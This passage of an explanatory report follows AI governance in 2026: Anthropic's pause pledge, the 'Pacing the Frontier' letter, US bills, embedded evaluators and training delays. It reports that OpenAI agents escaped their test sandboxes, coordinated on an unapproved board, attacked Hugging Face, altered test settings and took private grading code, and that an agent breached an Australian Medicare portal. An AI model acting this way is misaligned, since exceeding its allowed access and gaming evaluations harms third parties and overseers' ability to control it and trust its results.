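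Anthropic weakened its pause pledge but added reporting requirements. It must publish a safety roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". It must also publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review that assessment if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

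Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove that they would help someone make a weapon. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, it might be impossible for one company to provide the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. If it paused anyway, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

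The company also argued that the old policy had worked where its requirements were achievable. To meet its own rules, it built filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons and activated them with other protections in May 2025. The policy's deadline probably made this product change happen sooner.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why anyone else would commit to pausing if Anthropic could not.

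The critics are right that Anthropic's promise to pause was weaker than it appeared. Such a promise matters only when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that its competitors might not stop when it did. Anthropic can fairly reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that it explained the change openly.

California's SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its pledge. The company complies with the law through a separate document, and the law would let it weaken that document too if it published its reasons. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is much weaker than an obligation to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the company's refusal to make a unilateral commitment to pause.

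### Why Anthropic kept one limit and dropped the other

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that if one company holds back, a less cautious one may take its place. That argument also applies to the Pentagon dispute, but Anthropic still refused, and OpenAI took the Pentagon's work within hours.

There are principled reasons to treat the two cases differently. A company is more responsible for surveillance carried out with its own product than for dangers its competitors create. The military limits were also clearer, because Anthropic could tell whether a contract allowed autonomous weapons but often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

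Refusing the Pentagon also put one large customer and some related business at risk, while a long pause could have made Anthropic lose its place among the leading AI companies, and with it most of its revenue and influence. The Pentagon refusal is therefore good evidence that Amodei meant what he said about weapons and surveillance, but weak evidence that Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model while its competitors carried on.

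## July to December 2026: employees' warnings and governments' responses

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help make a joint slowdown possible, because no company wants to pause alone. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Members of Congress responded with letters, speeches and new bills, but had passed none of the bills by early December. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, and that attack could explain much of what politicians did afterwards.

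### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The company had meant to keep them isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test, not to steal the answers.

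On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed test settings and obtained private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that thezvi quotes in *AI #195*. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from test environments and reached real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

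OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The incident is hard to separate from a company warning, because most of what outsiders know about it comes from details OpenAI published. But a legislator can respond to an attack on a real company without trusting any builder's predictions. California and Australia both responded to incidents involving OpenAI without needing a whistleblower to alert them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Australia's government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister calling this "completely unacceptable", though he thought the direct effects were minor.

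### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), concerns a future danger. The signatories wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. If AI systems improve their successors, capabilities could advance faster than people can understand or control them. Society might then need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

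The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. The signatories did not list the tools. Any agreement to slow down would presumably need a way to check that a competitor, perhaps in China, was complying, and nobody had a reliable one.

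These employees only wanted the option to slow down later, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Unlike the pause letter's signatories in 2023, they did not ask anyone to stop training, which made it much easier for senior people to sign. Dario Amodei, who had not signed the pause letter, signed this one, along with his fellow Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. So did Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao; Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Other signatories included Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, and John Schulman, now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, who had both left OpenAI in 2024.

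The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, and its website soon listed 1,171. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the count had passed 1,300 by 9 September.

Most of these people risked little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, so their employees were publicly agreeing with their employers. No one promised to do anything, either. In a comment published with the letter, Schulman said he wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, but that was his own view. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which accurately described the position of OpenAI and its competitors.

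The number and seniority of the signatories make it hard for an outsider to dismiss the fear as limited to a few safety researchers. The people who run research at OpenAI and Meta signed. The signatories also asked the right institution, since no company can make a foreign competitor slow down.

Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to growing concern, such as that expressed in the letter. The Associated Press described narrower pauses, of some evaluations, which the companies announced when they disclosed the break-outs. In both accounts, the companies were dealing with unauthorised actions by their agents, so these incidents were probably the main cause of the pauses. The pauses were also limited. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

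### Coxon's resignation

On 7 or 8 September (news reports differ), Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that "neither company is acting responsibly".

Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not properly absorbed how much was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that no competitor would be as careful. Anthropic's founders had built the company on this argument, and Coxon was saying that sincere people who accepted it would end up racing like everyone else.

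The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views rather than people, so the real audience was probably smaller, though few researchers' resignations can have reached a larger one. People soon began to dispute his motives and what he had given up by leaving.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic then backed part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he judged current models to be low-risk. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that employees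 of AI companies were more worried the more senior they were. He said they carried on because of commercial pressure and because they feared less responsible competitors. He cited the summer's break-outs as evidence.

Hubinger's estimate was less unusual than it sounded. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. But it was new for a company's own alignment lead to give such an estimate while still employed there, weeks before the company hoped to sell shares to the public.

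In Hirschman's terms, Coxon chose exit, while Hubinger and Marks chose voice. They confirmed his account of what AI researchers fear, so Anthropic could not easily dismiss him as a disgruntled outlier. But Nolan does not quote either of them as agreeing that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly.

### What Washington was already doing

Washington had been arguing about AI for months when Coxon's posts appeared. In June President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and let them return on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order says it does not create one. On 4 August five Senate Democrats, including Mark Warner of Virginia, demanded answers about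 how officials judged a model's risk to national security, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

Members of Congress had also written several bills. The bills are easy to confuse because Warner sponsored two and the FRONTIER Act has two leading authors.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | When it became public | What it would do |
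|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | September 2025 | Have the Energy Department test the most advanced systems |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Draft in June 2026, bill text in July | Require independent audits and published safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years |
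| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Warner (Democrat) | 21 July 2026 | Give the National Security Agency access to models at least 21 days before release |
| Senate Commerce draft | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Terms reported in September 2026 | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models; override state laws |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Brian Schatz (Democrats) | September 2026 | Create a board with enforceable standards and access to models 45 days before release |

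Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to the text dated 22 July in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), though some coverage credits it to Trahan. It developed one part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), which was public by 4 June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it. Hawley's bill went to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 (LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Companies that ignored Hawley's bill would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

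Warner's July bill is separate from the one that failed in September. Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th)* shows that it went to the same committee on 21 July, and PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists Warner as the sponsor. Warner had a political reason to act that summer, since he was running for re-election in a state with many data centres and had made AI a defining issue of his campaign, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

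The Senate draft also had a predecessor, a similar bill that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had scheduled a markup (a meeting to amend a bill and vote on it), but he cancelled it before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. So at least four of these five efforts had begun before Coxon spoke, and three of the bills had a published text or draft before the employees' letter.

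### Three weeks in September

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that Coxon's posts had jolted lawmakers and that senators from both parties might introduce their bill as early as the following week. But the talks were already in trouble. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described how Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's leading Democrat, had aired her concerns on X on 9 September.

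The bill's outline became public on 11 September in a Reuters report, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). That fits its long-standing preference for federal rules over state ones. Anthropic was promoting its own draft bill.

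In the second week the president and the Speaker of the House made clear they did not want a law. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes the Speaker, Mike Johnson, saying of the companies: "If they want to slow it down, they should." He thought a government moratorium would end America's lead over China. Johnson was mostly answering a different argument, because the July letter had not requested a moratorium and its signatories had explained why companies could not slow down one at a time. The signatories shared his concern about China, which is why they wanted an international effort.

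Other politicians wanted Congress to act. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their year-old bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, promoted a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted a kill switch that companies would control, and planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill at once. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that anything larger "would be impossible" before the midterm elections. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of the bills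 to advance.

Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented the most drastic proposal on 23 September, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that by 28 September the only AI measure that looked able to pass before the elections concerned electricity bills.

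The Senate talks stopped the next day. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar had both confirmed the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that he was "frustrated by that". A markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of a new Congress.

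Two disagreements were the main obstacles to a Senate bill. Cruz wanted federal standards to replace what he called a patchwork of state laws, while Cantwell opposed overriding the states with a weak federal standard. They also disagreed about who should judge a model. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models, Cantwell wanted independent testing, and Cruz was wary of giving an agency too much power. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill acceptable to only one party could not pass. Any deal would also have needed Johnson to hold a House vote and Trump to sign the bill.

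### The blocked bill

Later on 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass his second bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill had no number yet. Schatz had co-sponsored it, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, spoke in favour.

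Warner's bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers of frontier models would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. The bill allowed more time to report ordinary incidents than California's SB 53, but unlike SB 53 it would have let the government set the standards.

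Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety, but objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said Congress should not legislate hastily. His objection about authority deserves some weight, because the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June under rules that even senators found opaque, and a future administration could use a stronger version of that power against a company it disliked. The draft Cruz was negotiating also let the government block models, but it included a right to go to court.

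The objection is weak evidence of how many senators supported the bill. Warner told the Senate that no member he had spoken to, in either party, thought it should do nothing. If he was right, senators widely agreed that there was a problem but agreed much less on the remedy. Warner must have expected an objection, and asking for unanimous consent was a quick way to put a Republican on record as blocking an AI safety bill five weeks before an election.

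### The White House accord

While the Senate declined to act, Trump and Johnson had lunch with the heads of technology companies, including Amodei, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Elon Musk appeared with the president afterwards. Later that day the White House published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the executives had signed.

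The accord's central sentence is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then lists specific steps, which Johnson described as strong internal controls with several layers of internal and external review. The accord has no legal force, but the signatories added that it might "over time" make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations. When asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

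The accord is voluntary, so it does not count as a change in practice. Companies had not consistently kept the similar promises they made to President Biden in 2023. Voluntary commitments can still be useful as a first step towards law. The Republican senator Thom Tillis, who had rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, wanted the industry to work out its own rules and perhaps a certification scheme, parts of which Congress could later make law. California did much the same when it made safety frameworks compulsory. But the president responded to the July signatories with an agreement that made each company responsible for itself, although they had said that companies could not solve the problem separately.

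That day, Schatz argued against relying on such promises. He asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves if doing so reduced their own value.

### How much the warnings caused

Nobody in Washington did what the letter's signatories had asked. In September, none of the bills with published outlines would have created international tools for pacing AI, and the accord didn't create them either. In his posts, as reported, Coxon made an accusation but didn't ask for a particular law, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success for him.

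Politicians cited both the warnings and the incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts, as quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Kim also cited safety incidents. Solender, however, credits the employees with reviving existing bills and counts several bipartisan efforts that began in the week after they spoke. A coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited both the warnings and the incidents in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, which called for binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. Trump rejected the industry's warnings.

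The incidents became public during the summer, but Congress went home in August without a markup, and the burst of activity came in the week after Coxon's resignation. This timing suggests that the break-in at Hugging Face was not enough by itself to make senators act. The evidence is weak, though, because senators were on holiday for much of the intervening period and news of further incidents kept arriving in September. Company heads were also calling for regulation by then, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported.

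Most likely, the incidents made the danger believable and the resignation made it seem urgent for about three weeks. Coxon gave legislators a reason to discuss bills they had already written, but he could not win them a majority. The talks ended because of disagreements over state laws and the power of agencies, which had begun years before his posts.

### Three proposals in December

AI legislation remained on Congress's agenda after the election. Cantwell had published a framework built on six principles in early October (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations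 of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest. It still contains no binding federal safety standards, but it drops a clause that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Some Democrats and safety groups had attacked that clause since the summer, so they have a stronger claim to credit for the change than any builder does.

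The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement is close to the licensing system that Sam Altman requested in 2023 and later opposed.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place embedded evaluators in AI companies. These are outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's, and under the act they would work for the government. The act would also make developers liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. If it had been law in July, Hugging Face would have been an obvious claimant. The liability provision looks more like a response to that kind of incident than to a resignation.

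The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This comes closer than any other proposal to what the July signatories wanted, but the limits would bind only American companies, so the international race the signatories described would continue. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028, but the signatories thought automated AI research might already be close.

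All three are only proposals. Any bill introduced in the current Congress will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes first. The Information reported that the administration kept its voluntary review of new models and was refusing in early November to release information about how the review worked.

### Britain's plan

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction, the same danger the July signatories had described.

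In 2027, Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants to use it to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The plan does not include an agreement to slow down, though disclosure and independent checks could help countries verify one. Burnham also said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

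At home Burnham was less ambitious. A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter (2026). Waiting makes some sense for a country that hosts few frontier AI companies, since a strict British law would not bind laboratories in California or China. But it also means British companies face no new duty until other governments reach an agreement, and Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park produced no binding duties.

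## September to December 2026: what companies did after calling for a slowdown

Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the company's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

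Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July and took his central phrase from it, but his two reasons were the pace of research and the attack, not his colleagues' warnings. He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense because, he wrote, models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

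He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company takes in embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side is complying.

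Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately. Amodei warned that parts of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. The third step is up to governments.

The step that Anthropic took alone, embedding evaluators, is meant to make later promises checkable. It does not slow anything down, because the evaluators can observe the company's work without limiting its speed. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, although bank supervisors have legal powers that evaluators invited by a company lack.

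### The evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic acted on this promise about five weeks later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

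*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove sensitive information. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

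Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because a report that helped competitors do research faster would defeat its own purpose. But METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outsiders most need to see evidence when experts could interpret it in different ways. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

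Some critics had expected little from the arrangement. A month before METR's access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it worked from also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

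METR was open about the removed evidence, which somewhat weakens the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because evaluators who find something alarming can tell the public some of it but can't stop a training run. Still, the access is a change in practice, because outside people now work in the company and have published a result, although it is a company rule that Anthropic can end.

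### What OpenAI paused, and what it kept building

Just before Amodei's essay, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its competitors, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Over the next few days he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moved (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). He also supported independent auditors and shared standards, and warned against leaving control of AI to a few organisations (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). These statements were favourable to Amodei's plan but did not commit OpenAI to any of it.

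OpenAI had already paused some training because of its own incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was also slowing the release of new models. But OpenAI's large training run began on 28 August, ten days after Heath's report.

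Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later described a pause in September. They wrote that after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI may have paused twice, or Altman and Brockman may have been describing the later part of one interrupted slowdown.

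OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to pause. Siddiqui reported that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing a large training run can free chips for paying customers. The safety reason could still be true, but the pause may have cost OpenAI less than it would have in a quieter month. By late November the company had released GPT-6.2 and was using a stronger model internally.

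By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The pauses support the second claim, but they do not refute Robinson, because a company can stop training after an accident and still have a culture that makes accidents more likely. As reported, OpenAI's reply described work already under way and did not include a new rule that outsiders could check.

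Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter while founding a competitor, was again trying to catch up. On 10 November he said that xAI's unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months, International Business Times UK reported. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it could expect competitors like xAI to keep trying to overtake it. Musk could also have wanted an agreed slowdown, since Amodei kept competing as well.

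### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced further steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its competitors or a law:

- It had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.
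- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- As an experiment, whenever it trained a model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

Anthropic wanted the extra six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and he was prepared to extend it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

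The three measures restrict different things. Pausing general release costs Anthropic sales and keeps a powerful model away from criminals, but the company can still use the model internally. If the main danger is AI speeding up AI research, internal use matters most, and only the 14-day wait restricts it directly.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require any of this. In February the company had refused to promise that it would pause on its own, keeping only the option to do so. It has now used that option once, which is better evidence of its intentions than the policy was. It also had a reputation to repair, since over a thousand people were signing a statement that called it unsafe while it was selling shares to the public.

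### Why six weeks might mean only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated how much difference the delay would make. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though the forecasters thought this estimate was slightly too low.

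The key assumption is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, with help from existing Claude models. The large run that begins in January can use whatever they learned in December, so the resulting model should be somewhat better than one started in November. Anthropic mainly loses the six weeks of help that its next model would have given researchers if it had arrived on time.

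An example with invented numbers shows how a long delay to a model can set research back by a much shorter time. Suppose the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster but arrives 42 days late. The company works at the old speed for those 42 days, so it loses 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the company would lose 21 days' work, which would take 14 days to make up at the new speed. The setback therefore depends heavily on how much each new model helps to build the next one, and nobody outside the companies knows that well.

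The shorter wait has a larger effect in the same forecast, because Anthropic would repeat it with every important new model and because it keeps the model out of the research that speeds everything up.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
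| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

All of these are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's experiment is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei would impose by law.

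Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half of its lead. Customers can switch to a better model in an afternoon, and Anthropic had just sold shares to investors who expected it to grow. One reader pointed out that Anthropic was making a further sacrifice by moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

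Both sides could be right, because a delay can hurt one company and still do little to postpone the danger. But the forecasters' reasoning somewhat weakens Amodei's claim. If research continues and the January run starts from better methods, Anthropic loses less of its lead than it would by stopping all work for six weeks.

Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend those weeks on the later stages of training. A third commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a blatant deception. The METR team may be a better safeguard, since Amodei described a role for embedded evaluators that includes checking whether Anthropic keeps its commitments.

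The larger disagreement is about how much time the world needs. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they consider an international agreement essential. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

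Amodei also hopes to influence competitors by example. He wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) responded to that admission in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued that Anthropic draws others into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for better safety, and that this is a poor bargain if the best safety practices are still inadequate.

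### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Altman and Brockman published their own plan, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading company should make the same commitment.

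A limit needs a measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity the week before. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes it as a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. To calculate perplexity, researchers take a passage the model has not seen and look at the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

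perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If the model gave each correct piece a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A one-in-two chance gives a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. The score is evidence of ability because good prediction requires knowledge. For example, a model can't reliably predict the last line of a calculation unless it can do the calculation.

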